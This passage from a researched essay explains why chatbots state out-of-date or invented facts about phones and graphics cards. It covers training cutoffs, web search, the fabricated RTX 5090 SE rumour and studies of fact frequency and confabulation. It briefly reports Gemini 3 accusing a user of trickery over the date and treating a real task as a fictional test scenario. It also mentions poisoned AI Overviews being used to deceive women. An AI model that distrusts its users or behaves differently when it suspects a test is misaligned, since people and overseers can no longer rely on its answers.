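On *New York Times* articles, by contrast, the models' effective cutoffs matched the stated ones. Newspapers add new articles and mostly leave old ones unchanged, whereas Wikipedia's editors keep rewriting the same page, so an old copy can contradict a new one. Product information includes both reviews that stay the same and pages that describe a phone as forthcoming and need rewriting after the launch. Old copies of those pages may remain in the training data.

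These were small models by today's standards, and developers may since have got better at favouring recent text. But the mismatch was still present in GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025 with a stated cutoff of July 2024. Pęzik and colleagues found that its accuracy fell on questions about news from September 2023.

The last months before a cutoff are also likely to have thin coverage, because people go on writing about a product long after its launch. Suppose that people publish 400 pages about a phone before it comes out, all calling it forthcoming, and then 200 pages a month that treat it as released. If a company collects its training data m months after the launch, the share of pages that call the phone forthcoming is:

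400 ÷ (400 + 200m)

A month after launch, two-thirds of the text about the product still describes it as a rumour, and after a year one-seventh does. A model's training data can therefore run past the launch and still mostly describe the product as a rumour. The numbers are invented, and real coverage does not arrive at a steady rate because reviews cluster around the launch, but the rumour pages always start accumulating first.

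The measurements by Pęzik and colleagues fit this only loosely. Grok-4's accuracy fell for events from November 2024 and again for events from January 2025, which looks like its training data running out over a couple of months. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy declined over a much longer period. On a scale from 0 to 2, its answers averaged 1.25 for events before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024 and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have trained the model on data up to early 2023 and then added a smaller amount of later material.

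That explanation may be wrong, because four other models in their results also first drop in the last week of February 2023: Google's Gemma 3 27B, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and two versions of Mistral Medium. Four companies are unlikely to have ended a stage of training in the same fortnight. The questions may have become harder at that point, or the companies may have used the same web data.

### The year that a model's sentences imply

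ChatGPT could have worked out that "Fall 2024" in old text was in the past if it had today's date in its input and used it. Research from 2026 suggests why having the date may not be enough.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured the current year in two ways. The first used verb tenses. They gave each model the opening "In 1960 there", "In 2040 there" and so on, and compared the probabilities of past forms such as "was" with those of present and future forms such as "is" and "will". The implied year is the first one for which the present and future forms are more likely:

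implied year = the first year y for which P(past | y) < P(present or future | y)

Across 13 models trained only to predict text, the implied year differed from the end of the training data by about ten months on average. In eight of them, it was earlier than the year the data ended, as one would expect if the final months have thin coverage.

The second measure was to ask for the current year, which models learn to answer in post-training. OLMo2-1B, a small model, gave very different years in response to ten versions of the question before post-training, but its answers agreed on 2023 afterward.

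The researchers then told models what year it was, using every year from 1900 to 2250. A version of OLMo2-1B trained on such instructions stated the right year 94.6 per cent of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7 per cent of the time. A much larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, always stated the year it had been given, and its tenses matched 53.3 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning on text with altered years and editing the model directly also failed to change both measures reliably.

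So a chatbot may correctly reply that it is 2025 and still write that a phone "is expected" in 2024. This is an inference from a narrow test. The models were smaller than those behind the main chatbots, and the test only looked at verbs after one kind of opening. Most of the years tested were also decades away from the training data, whereas Gallagher's question involved a gap of a year or so. OLMo2-1B did shift its tenses to match when told that it was 2029, so models may adjust to a small gap more easily than one would expect from the overall figures.

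In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested Google's Gemini 3 around its launch, as Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reported. The model's first-stage training data ended in 2024, and it had no internet connection. When Karpathy told it that the year was 2025, it rejected the date and accused him of trickery. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, it accepted the date only after it got access to live information, and then apologised.

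*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports the same thing in ordinary work. Gemini 3 Pro was asked to edit a newsletter about recent events, and a summary of its reasoning included the line "I must treat this as a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date."

Karpathy and Gallagher were both right, but neither could persuade the chatbot. But a chatbot trained to give in whenever a user insists would also agree that the RTX 5090 Ti was on sale. OpenAI revised its published guidelines in August 2026 to clarify how its models should handle "false or unsupported premises". To check a premise about a launch after its training cutoff, a chatbot has to look it up.

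### Whether ChatGPT searched the web

ChatGPT could search the web in June 2025, and Gallagher asks why it apparently did not. It cited websites when he typed "Best EVs 2025" but none when he asked about a phone for a middle-aged man. Most likely, ChatGPT searched for the EV request and answered the phone question from its training alone, and the words "best phone" then triggered another search. Neither T3 nor OpenAI confirms this, and a lack of citations does not prove that ChatGPT didn't search.

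If this explanation is right, the wording of each question determined whether ChatGPT searched the web. "Best EVs 2025" and "best phone" both read like search queries, and the first contains a year. A request for phone advice for a middle-aged man does not obviously depend on the date, although the answer changes every September. "Is there a newer model?" clearly does, but a chatbot whose training data describe the iPhone 16 as forthcoming can answer it without searching. According to OpenAI's January 2025 release note, more recent training data made it easier for GPT-4o to frame its web searches, which suggests that training data also affect how well a model searches.

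The earlier conversation may also have mattered. By the time Gallagher asked for a picture, the model's input included its own statements that the phone was not out, which made another denial more likely. T3 does not say whether he typed "best phone" into a new conversation or whether ChatGPT opened the review he pointed to. If it received only a link, it had little evidence beyond what he told it.

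### Similar answers in 2026

On 9 September 2026 Apple announced its first folding phone, the iPhone Duo. The next day Vijay Shekhar Sharma, the founder of the Indian payments company Paytm, posted four chatbots' replies to the question "Do you know about iPhone Duo?" Grok, Gemini and Claude described the phone. ChatGPT replied that it did not recognise the name as an official Apple product and asked where he had seen it, according to NDTV's *Paytm CEO Tests Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT on iPhone Duo* (2026). Sharma commented that ChatGPT had to search the web before saying no.

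Sharma got a milder reply than Gallagher did. The Duo was not due in shops until 23 October, and ChatGPT allowed that it might be a new model, so the reply was closer to an abstention than to a false denial. Still, a search would have given Sharma a proper answer.

Claude did worse in a test reported in *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?* (Tom's Guide, 2026), published after the same Apple event. Asked for the newest iPhone, ChatGPT and Gemini correctly named the iPhone 18 Pro, the Pro Max and the Duo, but Claude replied, "The newest iPhones are the iPhone 17 series." Claude had web search switched on and correctly described the new version of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, in the same test.

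Claude described the Duo when Sharma asked about it by name but left it out when Tom's Guide asked what was newest, and ChatGPT did the reverse. Each result is a single reported answer, so chance or different model versions could explain this. For Claude, the wording could explain it too. An unfamiliar name gives a model a reason to search, but it can answer a question about "the newest iPhone" from old data without any sign that something is missing.

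## The invented RTX 5090 SE and chatbots that search the web

A web search can correct an out-of-date chatbot only if the pages it returns are reliable. Around 10 July 2026, the site GameGPU reported that Nvidia was "rumored to be releasing" a graphics card called the GeForce RTX 5090 SE. The story gave a detailed specification and a price of $1,500 but cited no source. People on the social network X reposted it, including several whom the hardware journalist Ben Hardwidge thought usually reliable. Hardwidge rebutted the story in Club386's *No, Nvidia isn’t launching a GeForce RTX 5090 SE*.

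Nvidia does not appear to have announced such a card since. This doesn't prove GameGPU invented it, because companies sometimes drop products before launch. But the sites that repeated the story generally credited GameGPU and had no evidence of their own.

Hardwidge also suspected that AI wrote the story. The named author seemed to publish about 11 stories a day and had no contact details and a biography page with only a picture. The story contained padding such as "ready-to-use high-performance gaming systems". GameGPU's page on a real card, the RTX 5070 Ti, listed 64MB of L2 cache, which is the figure for the RTX 5080. A language model could make that mistake, but so could a hurried person reading the wrong column. Hardwidge wrote that he couldn't be sure, but a search tool can retrieve the page whether a person or a model wrote it.

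### How one report became many

MPAK's *Nvidia готовит GeForce RTX 5090 SE* (2026) repeated the story in Russian on 11 July, followed by Clubic's *Une GeForce RTX 5090 SE chez NVIDIA plutôt qu'une RTX 5080 Ti?* (2026) in French on 12 July and Schräer's *Gerücht über abgespecktes SE-Modell der GeForce RTX 5090* (2026) in German on 13 July. TechSpot and HWCooling's *Nvidia plans GeForce RTX 5090 SE graphics* both listed the full specification as a rumour, and HWCooling warned that the report came from a less established source.

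GameGPU had called the card "rumored" without identifying anyone spreading the rumour. Within three days, other sites were repeating GameGPU's figures, which made the label accurate.

Some of the caution disappeared as the story spread. WhatPSU's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 SE* credited GameGPU, but it began by stating that Nvidia "is preparing to launch" the card and described its design in the present tense. A chatbot that retrieved only part of this page could easily write about the card as a forthcoming product.

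A chatbot that counts pages with the same numbers as separate confirmations, without tracing where the figures came from, will be far too confident if they all copied one report. Suppose a report of a new card is twice as likely to appear if the card is real as if it is not. Ten independent reports would multiply the odds that the card is real by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, while ten copies of one report would multiply them by only 2.

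### Twelve memory chips

Most of the claimed values were reasonable for a card between the RTX 5080 and the RTX 5090.

| | RTX 5080 | Claimed RTX 5090 SE | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA cores | 10,752 | 14,080 | 21,760 |
| Memory | 16 GB | 32 GB | 32 GB |
| Memory bus | 256 bits | 384 bits | 512 bits |
| Power | 360 watts | 500 watts | 575 watts |
| Launch price | $999 | $1,500 | $1,999 |

The bus width is exactly halfway between those of the two real cards, and the price is a dollar away from halfway. Nvidia might choose similar values if it wanted to fill the gap, so the pattern doesn't show that anyone made them up. The combination of memory and bus width is the problem.

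The memory bus is the set of connections between the graphics processor and its memory chips. Each chip of GDDR7, the type of memory on these cards, connects to 32 bits of the bus, so a 384-bit bus normally has room for 12 chips:

384 ÷ 32 = 12

Nvidia uses GDDR7 chips that hold either 2 GB or 3 GB, which gives two possible totals:

12 × 2 GB = 24 GB

12 × 3 GB = 36 GB

Neither is the claimed 32 GB. The figure of 32 bits per chip matches Nvidia's real cards. The RTX 5080 has a 256-bit bus and eight 2 GB chips, for a total of 16 GB. The RTX 5090 has a 512-bit bus and sixteen such chips, for a total of 32 GB. Nvidia also made a version of the RTX 5090 for China with a 384-bit bus, and Brosdahl reported in The FPS Review that it had 24 GB.

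Manufacturers can also attach two chips to each 32-bit connection. The RTX Pro 6000, a professional card with the same GB202 processor as the RTX 5090, has 96 GB of memory (Lilly, 2026, *NVIDIA May Scrap RTX 5090 Production To Feed Surging AI Demand*). It uses 3 GB chips (TechPowerUp, 2025), so it must have 32 of them, twice as many as the RTX 5090. With two chips per connection, a 384-bit bus would take 24 chips and give 48 GB with 2 GB chips or 72 GB with 3 GB chips, which is even further from the claim.

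Hardwidge called 32 GB on this bus "a technical impossibility", but this goes slightly too far because Nvidia could mix the two sizes. If a of the 12 chips hold 3 GB and the rest hold 2 GB, the total is:

3a + 2(12 − a) = 24 + a

This comes to 32 GB when a is 8, so a card with eight 3 GB chips and four 2 GB chips would match the claim. Notebookcheck's *GeForce RTX 5090 SE rumour raises more questions than answers* pointed this out and noted that Nvidia had mixed chip sizes on an older card, the GTX 550 Ti, to fit 1 GB on a 192-bit bus.

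A mixed card would have a serious drawback because part of its memory would be slower. Graphics cards spread data across all their memory chips so that they can read from them at the same time. HWCooling calculated that the first 24 GB on the supposed RTX 5090 SE could use all 12 chips, with a bandwidth of 1,344 GB per second. The last 8 GB would exist only on the eight larger chips, so its bandwidth would fall to 896 GB per second. HotHardware's *Is NVIDIA Releasing A Cheaper GeForce RTX 5090 SE?* compared this to the GTX 970 of 2014, which had 3.5 GB of fast memory and 0.5 GB of much slower memory and led to a class-action lawsuit. HotHardware added that Nvidia had ruled out mixed chips, though in reference to the RTX 40 series.

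Memory prices make the design even less likely. In August 2026 HotHardware relayed an unconfirmed claim that a 3 GB chip cost $60 to $70 and a 2 GB chip about $20. At those prices, the RTX 5090's sixteen chips would cost about $320, and the RTX 5090 SE's mix of chips would cost $560 to $640. Nvidia would pay roughly twice as much for the same amount of memory, some of it slower, on a card with a launch price about $500 lower.

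### What a consistency check can show

Each of GameGPU's main figures looks plausible alone, and the problem appears only in a calculation that uses two of them. A language model that adds one likely value after another can easily make this kind of mistake, since "32 GB" and "384-bit" both appear often in descriptions of expensive graphics cards. A model could catch the mistake by calculating the number of chips before it answers.

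OS/2 Museum noticed a similar mismatch in one of Google's AI answers about the nonexistent PS/2 Model 280. The answer gave the computer a 286 processor and up to 128MB of memory, but a 286 has only 24 address lines, so it can address at most 16MB (2²⁴ bytes).

Passing such a check is much weaker evidence, because anyone who copies Nvidia's usual ratios will get numbers that agree. GameGPU's other figures do agree. It claimed that the card had 110 active streaming multiprocessors, the blocks into which Nvidia groups its cores, and 14,080 CUDA cores. That makes 128 cores per block, the same as on the RTX 5090.

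The leaked specifications for Nvidia's RTX 50 Super cards also pass the memory test, which shows only that Nvidia could build the cards. The supposed RTX 5070 Ti Super has 24 GB on a 256-bit bus, which matches eight 3 GB chips, and the supposed RTX 5070 Super has 18 GB on a 192-bit bus, which matches six.

Failing the check is stronger evidence than passing it. If, for illustration, 99 per cent of real specifications pass and 80 per cent of invented ones do, a pass multiplies the odds that a specification is real by about 1.2 (0.99 ÷ 0.80). A failure divides those odds by 20 (0.01 ÷ 0.20).

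Retelling a rumour can also fix a faulty specification. Notebookcheck and HotHardware said 32 GB would require mixed chips, and both doubted that Nvidia would use them. By 13 July, Schräer reported the mixture as part of the rumour, and WhatPSU stated it as a feature of the card. Niederste-Berg's *Neues GPU-Gerücht macht die Runde* instead listed 24 GB, made up of twelve 2 GB chips. A chatbot that found only that version would have a specification that passes the check, although the card was no more likely to exist.

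### Three faults in search-grounded answers

A search-grounded answer can go wrong in three ways, and the link beneath the answer helps the user in only two of them.

| Fault | What the user finds at the link | What could prevent the fault |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot accurately reports a false page | The same false claim | Judging whether the page is reliable |
| The chatbot misapplies a true page | Correct facts about something else | Comparing the name in the question with the name on the page |
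| The search finds no relevant page, but the chatbot answers anyway | Nothing that supports the answer | Declining when the results do not cover the subject |

In the 2023 Tom's Hardware test, Avram Piltch tried Bard and Google's Search Generative Experience (SGE), an experimental feature that added AI answers to search results. SGE described the iPhone 18 as a phone on sale and linked to two sites with pages about it. One of them, Specifications Plus, gave the phone an "A20 Bionic" processor and a 50-megapixel camera. The iPhone 14 Pro had an A16 Bionic, so the site may have counted forward four generations, as a language model might. Piltch concluded that SGE was taking false information from an unreliable source, not making it up.

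In August 2026, a Google AI answer said that one of Flock Safety's licence-plate cameras contained up to five grams of gold and between two and 23 pounds of copper. The whole camera weighs about three pounds. According to Digital Citizen's *Google AI Overview Mistakes Flock Camera Memes for Facts*, the figures apparently came from internet jokes, and Google later changed the answer to explain this. Checking the copper figures against the camera's weight would have exposed the higher one as false, but not the lower one.

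Someone may also publish a false page to deceive people. The FBI alleges that a man used poisoned AI Overviews, the summaries Google puts in its search results, to convince women that he was an American football player, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*. Someone could try the same thing to promote an imaginary graphics card.

Bing Chat misapplied articles about 2023 phones when it compared the iPhone 18 with the Galaxy S27. The articles were accurate, so choosing more reliable sites would not have prevented the mistake.

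The clearest example of the remaining fault comes from outside hardware. SAN's *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts* describes a search for the meaning of "milk the thunder", a made-up phrase. The AI Overview gave a meaning and cited an article about strange English expressions that did not mention the phrase. Google's answers about the PS/2 Model 280 may show the same fault, or they could be a mix of details from pages about real PS/2 models. The published extracts are not enough to tell.

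*Only the facts* (Diaz, 2026) reports that Google made the source links in its AI answers more prominent in October 2026 so that users could check facts. The links should help people notice when a page covers a different product or does not support the answer. They help much less when the linked page itself confidently describes the iPhone 18 or the RTX 5090 SE.

### How often AI search is wrong

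Sims reports in *Google's AI search is producing millions of wrong answers every day* that the AI company Oumi measured the accuracy of Google's AI Overviews for the *New York Times*. Oumi analysed 4,326 Google searches using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. It found that AI Overviews were accurate 85 per cent of the time in October 2025, when they used Gemini 2, and 91 per cent in February 2026, when they used Gemini 3.

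Over the same period, the share of searches in which Oumi found discrepancies between the answer and the linked pages rose from 37 per cent with Gemini 2 to 56 per cent with Gemini 3. If 9 per cent of Gemini 3's answers were wrong, at least 47 per cent of its searches produced a correct answer that the linked pages did not properly support. Gemini may have written many of these answers from its training, or from pages that it did not cite.

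Google called the test flawed and argued that the questions did not reflect what people search for. Oumi also used AI tools to evaluate the answers, and these tools can make mistakes. In Google's internal tests, Gemini 3 hallucinated 28 per cent of the time without search. If the two tests are comparable, search removed about two-thirds of the errors.

None of these figures measures how often AI Overviews invent details about nonexistent hardware. SimpleQA's questions have correct answers, so a system can do well by finding the right page. An imaginary graphics card has no such page, so the system has to recognise that the pages it did find are unreliable or about something else. The error rate for these questions could be much higher than 9 per cent, or lower if a lack of results makes the system decline to answer.

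### When search helps a model abstain

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested models on nonexistent terms and names, mostly from science, medicine, law and public events. They also noticed that the consumer versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude search the web before answering, which often helps them abstain. They suggest that the search probably returns no matches, which gives the model a reason to decline. They observed this informally and give no figures.

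A search can also help a model tell an imaginary card from one released after its knowledge cutoff. The search should return thousands of pages about the real card, but none about the imaginary one unless someone has written about it.

Jung and Gonen list three situations in which search does not solve the problem. A search for a rare term may return a few matches, but the model may still fabricate details because it learned so little about the term in training. Searches in languages other than English may find too little about things that do exist, so the model declines when it should answer. It could, for example, deny the existence of a phone sold mainly in one country. Finally, privacy, safety or cost prevents some organisations from letting a model search at all, including in fields such as health and national security, where mistakes matter most.

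Before GameGPU's story about the RTX 5090 SE, a search for that exact name would probably have found nothing, and a cautious chatbot could have declined to give specifications for that reason. A few days later, the same search could find a processor, a memory size and a price, repeated in several languages, although Nvidia had announced nothing.

The same search could find Hardwidge's article and the objections from Notebookcheck and HotHardware. A chatbot that read them could answer that the card is a rumour from one site, that Nvidia has not announced it, and that the claimed memory would need an unusual mixture of chips. To do so, it would have to give a few critical articles more weight than a larger number of pages that repeat the specification.

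## Experiments on how often a fact appears in training data

Bard may have made up figures for graphics cards because its training data contained little about them, but outsiders can't check this without access to that data. Researchers have measured how training coverage affects models' accuracy on trivia, fictional people and academic references. None of these experiments tested facts about hardware, so they are evidence about graphics cards only by analogy.

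### Counting the documents that contain an answer

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) published one of the first large studies, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They took general-knowledge questions from two large sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and counted the training documents from which a model could have learned each answer. For a question about the city where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. To find these documents, they used software to match names in 2.1 terabytes of training text to database entries, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

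The counts are rough because a document can mention both names without stating the fact. The researchers read one matched document for each of 300 questions. A third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27 per cent contained something relevant.

The document counts still predicted accuracy well. BLOOM, the largest model tested, has 176 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. It answered about 25 per cent of TriviaQA questions correctly when its training data contained around ten relevant documents, and over 55 per cent when it contained around 10,000.

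The number of documents that mentioned only Dante, or only Florence, also predicted accuracy overall, but did not predict it for questions where the two names appeared together fewer than five times. Accuracy seems to depend on how often the text connects the name with the answer. A graphics card can appear on thousands of pages that never give its cache size.

This is only a correlation, and questions about rare facts might be harder. But when the researchers looked at people who could read the relevant text, they found that people were most accurate on the Natural Questions items with the fewest related documents in the training data.

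The researchers also tested the cause directly by training a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice. They trained the first version on a large collection of web pages. They then took 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of document counts, deleted every relevant document, and trained a second version on the remaining 70 per cent or so of the collection. The second version did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. It did about as well as the first on questions with few, because the first version had rarely answered those correctly either.

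The second version also had 30 per cent less training, which made it slightly worse in general. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) controlled for this in an experiment with English and Persian text. Accuracy fell when the researchers removed the evidence for the facts, but barely changed when they removed a similar amount of other text at random.

### Page views as a measure of coverage

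Outsiders cannot count documents in training data that a company keeps private. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used an easier measure, the monthly views of the Wikipedia page about a question's subject. They wrote roughly 14,000 questions of 16 types, such as who directed a film, and called the set PopQA. They tested ten models on it, including two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.

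GPT-3 answered 35 per cent of the questions correctly, and the models generally did better on more popular subjects. The correlation between a subject's page views and accuracy was about 0.4 for the newer GPT-3 model and 0.1 for one of the smallest models. Page views measure what people read rather than what a model was trained on, and the study did not remove any training data, so it cannot explain why popularity predicts accuracy.

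Popularity mattered less for some types of question, such as those about countries. Models can often guess the answers to these from the form of a name or by giving a common answer. They can probably also guess a graphics card's memory, which comes in only a few sizes, so a correct "16 GB" is weaker evidence that a model has stored the fact than a correct clock speed would be.

### Larger models and retrieved text

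The two studies reached different conclusions about whether larger models solve the problem. On the 4,000 least popular PopQA questions, Mallen and colleagues found that a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15 or 16 per cent (the paper gives both figures), one with 20 billion scored 16, and the newer GPT-3 model scored 19. Greater size helped mainly with popular subjects.

Kandpal and colleagues found that BLOOM improved steadily but slowly on rare facts as it got larger. If the trend continued, BLOOM would need over 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions from the Natural Questions dataset with fewer than 100 relevant documents in the training data. The largest BLOOM model is more than five million times smaller. The paper's introduction gives 10¹⁵ parameters instead, but both estimates extrapolate far beyond the sizes of the models tested.

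Collecting more text might not help either. The researchers compared five collections and found that the same facts tended to be rare in all of them. The rank correlations between their document counts ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 means an identical order.

Both studies found that retrieval, which adds relevant text to the question, helped most with rare facts. On the least popular PopQA questions, a model with 2.7 billion parameters and one retrieved paragraph did better than GPT-3 alone. But on 10 per cent of all PopQA questions, GPT-3 was right without the retrieved paragraph and wrong with it. Only 14 per cent of those paragraphs contained the correct answer, compared with 42 per cent of all retrieved paragraphs. Bing Chat's answer about the 9950X3D may be a similar case, since the article it retrieved was about a different processor.

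Mallen and colleagues therefore tried retrieving text only for less popular subjects, which gave their best result on PopQA, 46.5 per cent. However, PopQA does not test facts that have recently changed. A chatbot that skipped the search for popular subjects would have skipped it for the iPhone 16, which had plenty of coverage in 2025, much of it out of date.

### Experiments that control the number of repetitions

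Researchers can avoid guessing what a model has read by inventing the facts. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) describes a design with made-up people who each have six facts, such as a birth date and an employer. The design divides these people evenly into nine groups, whose biographies appear 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 times in training. Nothing else systematically distinguishes the groups, so a consistent difference in recall must come from repetition.

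*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports another experiment of this kind, which added invented facts to the training data of small models with 360 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly over the first 300 or so appearances of a fact and levelled off at around 1,000. These thresholds may not apply to larger models. According to the study, learning appears much slower in research on natural text, possibly because that research counts pages that name the subject but leave out the fact.

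Repetition makes learning more likely but does not guarantee it. *Rewriting History* (2025) added or removed documents relevant to particular facts before training. Additions consistently helped models learn the facts, and removals consistently made learning them harder. But some models failed to learn a fact despite the additions, and some learned one despite the removals.

### When confident errors begin

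In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tracked small models as they trained on made-up biographies. The models first learned how common each answer was overall, such as which universities appeared most often. Their performance then plateaued before they began to learn which facts belonged to which person.

The level middle phase lasted longer when there were more people to learn about. It was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, unless the imbalance became extreme. The researchers set how often each person appeared, so this is evidence that the imbalance caused the change. During this phase, the models developed the internal mechanism for looking up a person's facts by name, and frequent examples seem to have made this happen sooner. Heavy coverage of a few famous subjects may therefore help a model start learning about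 the rest.

The researchers also tested the models on people who were not in the training data. Without information about a person, the best prediction is one that matches how common each answer is overall. The usual measure of error in training is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Someone with no information about individuals can achieve an average error of:

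−Σ p(v) ln p(v)

Here p(v) is the share of people for whom the answer is v. As an invented hardware example, suppose graphics cards came with four memory sizes, all equally common. A model that gave each size a probability of 0.25 would have an average error of ln 4, or about 1.39. If it instead assigned 0.90 to one size at random and divided the rest equally among the others, its average error would rise to about 2.58, so being confident without information would make its predictions worse.

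The models began giving confident wrong answers about people who were not in the training data at the same time as they began answering correctly about people who were. They were less confident on average about the unseen people, so their probabilities partly indicated which people they had learned about.

Every biography gave all six facts and none described a person as unknown, so the models had no examples of abstention to learn from. The experiment shows that learning to recall facts can produce confident errors even when the training data contains no misleading text. It didn't measure how often chatbots make such errors after post-training teaches them to decline.

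When the researchers trained a model further on new biographies, it quickly got worse at recalling the original people and was slow to learn the new ones. Mixing in some of the old biographies helped only partly. If larger models behave similarly, a company can't easily fix an out-of-date chatbot by briefly training it on this year's product launches.

### Stored facts that a model fails to recall

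A wrong answer does not prove that the fact is missing from the model. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the passage leading up to the fact and asked it to finish the sentence or answer a question. They then asked ordinary questions without the passage.

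GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts by this measure, but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third when they had to answer immediately. Rare facts were much harder to recall than to store. The table shows Gemini 3 Pro's results for facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages.

| | Most viewed pages | Least viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
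| Facts the model had stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts it recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% |

The models in the 2022 studies may therefore have stored some of the rare facts they failed on, although in smaller models the gap in storage between rare and common facts is also large. The comparison still relies on page views and shows only a correlation. Wikipedia covers fairly prominent subjects, so the results may be too optimistic for a specification that appears on only a few shop pages.

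Many chatbots now write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Doing so raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20.1 percentage points for the least viewed pages and 11.3 for the most viewed. The improvement is surprising because the questions needed only a single fact, not a calculation or a chain of deductions.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why reasoning helps. They used models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the stored facts were the same in both conditions. In one test they replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6 per cent without reasoning to 26.2 per cent on one set of questions, and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on another. Writing the phrase once helped less, so some of the benefit came from the extra computation.

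Recalling related facts helped too. The model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but got it right when it reasoned by listing the kings in order. The researchers then extracted the related facts, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with reasoning switched off, and it was right again. Across both sets of questions, supplying related facts helped more than supplying meaningless text of similar length, which is evidence that the facts themselves caused part of the improvement.

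But the model can invent these intermediate facts. On the first set of questions, 41.4 per cent of answers were correct when all the facts in the reasoning were true, and 26.4 per cent when at least one was false. Hard questions might lead to both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question, and a smaller gap remained. They did not test the effect of inserting false facts, so this part of the evidence is correlational.

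Every question in these tests had a real answer. If a model is asked about an imaginary graphics card, reasoning might help it notice that it can't recall a launch. Reasoning could also lead it to list earlier cards and their memory sizes, which would make it more likely to answer with the next number in the series.

### Coverage and accuracy in recent models

*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coverage still mattered in newer and larger models. The researchers asked 38 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, for ten academic references on each of 24 topics. An automated service checked whether the references existed, and another model judged whether they were relevant. The researchers combined the results into a score from 0 to 1. They estimated each topic's coverage from the number of scholarly works about it.

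For 16 models of known size, the best-fitting formula was:

score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of works on the topic. According to this formula, a model that scores 0.50 on one topic would score about 0.61 on a topic with ten times as many works. A model ten times as large would score about 0.81 on the original topic.

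Model size and topic coverage together explained 60 per cent of the variation in scores. Much of the rest probably reflects differences in training, since models of the same size differed by as much as 0.23. Even DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had the highest overall score, fell from 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, to 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with only 32.

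The smallest models often filled in a template. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references on political science, and eight were the same book with different publication years. Qwen3 8B cited an author called Smith on all 24 topics. Bard may also have filled in a template when it produced its table for the imaginary Radeon.

Smith and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational because they could not see or change the training data. One of them co-founded the service that checked the references. Its verdicts matched human reviewers' on 94.4 per cent of ratings, and it never marked a fabricated reference as real.

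*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) measured where the correct answer ranked when two smaller models gave confident wrong answers. For common facts, its first token typically ranked fifth or sixth among the possible next tokens. For obscure facts, it typically ranked 16th in one model and 42nd in the other, and over a third of the time it was not in the top 100. Asking the same question again is therefore less likely to produce the right answer when the fact is obscure.

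### Accuracy and abstention

These studies explain why models do better on well-covered facts, but accuracy is only one part of a model's behaviour:

share correct + share wrong + share abstained = 1

A model that gets 25 per cent of questions right might invent answers to the rest, decline to answer them, or do some of each. Smith and colleagues told their models to provide only a list, and received 8,913 of the 9,120 references they requested. Only one model refused a topic outright. The study therefore measures how coverage affects accuracy when a model has little opportunity to decline.

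A model asked for the specifications of a nonexistent product can't give correct ones, so it can only make them up or decline to answer. Kandpal and colleagues can't show how often each happens, because they discarded questions with no matching documents as probable software errors. Their graph of accuracy against the number of matching documents therefore starts at one.

*It's All Training* (2026) tested models on Wikipedia subjects held out of a synthetic training set. When a subject's name still appeared in that set, the paper's own model abstained 59 per cent of the time and another model, OLMoE, 2 per cent. The models differed in both training data and training methods, so the comparison does not identify the cause of the gap. Both abstained less on these subjects than on subjects whose names never appeared, which suggests that familiarity has some effect on abstention.

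Later work examines the limits of training data coverage more directly. PhantomBench tests how similarly a model responds to rare and nonexistent things, and a mathematical argument about guessing starts from facts that appear exactly once in the training data.

### A hypothetical flagship and its regional variant

Suppose Corvid's flagship, the imaginary Corvid 800, has 24 GB of memory, and the company also sells a 16 GB version, the Corvid 800 R, in one country. The Corvid 900 still does not exist. The page counts and replies in this table are invented.

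| Card | Training pages that give its memory | Correct answer | Plausible reply from a model that rarely abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corvid 800 | 4,000 | 24 GB | 24 GB |
| Corvid 800 R | 3 | 16 GB | 24 GB |
| Corvid 900 | 0 | No such card | 32 GB |

The model is likely to get the flagship right. It gets the 800 R wrong because it has too much information about a card with nearly the same name. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) produced this kind of interference deliberately by changing how often training text linked people to institutions. The models then read biographies that linked two people to the same institution. A question that mentioned the institution pushed them towards the person whom training had linked to it more often, even when that was the wrong answer. The effect went in the same direction in all nine combinations of model and training run.

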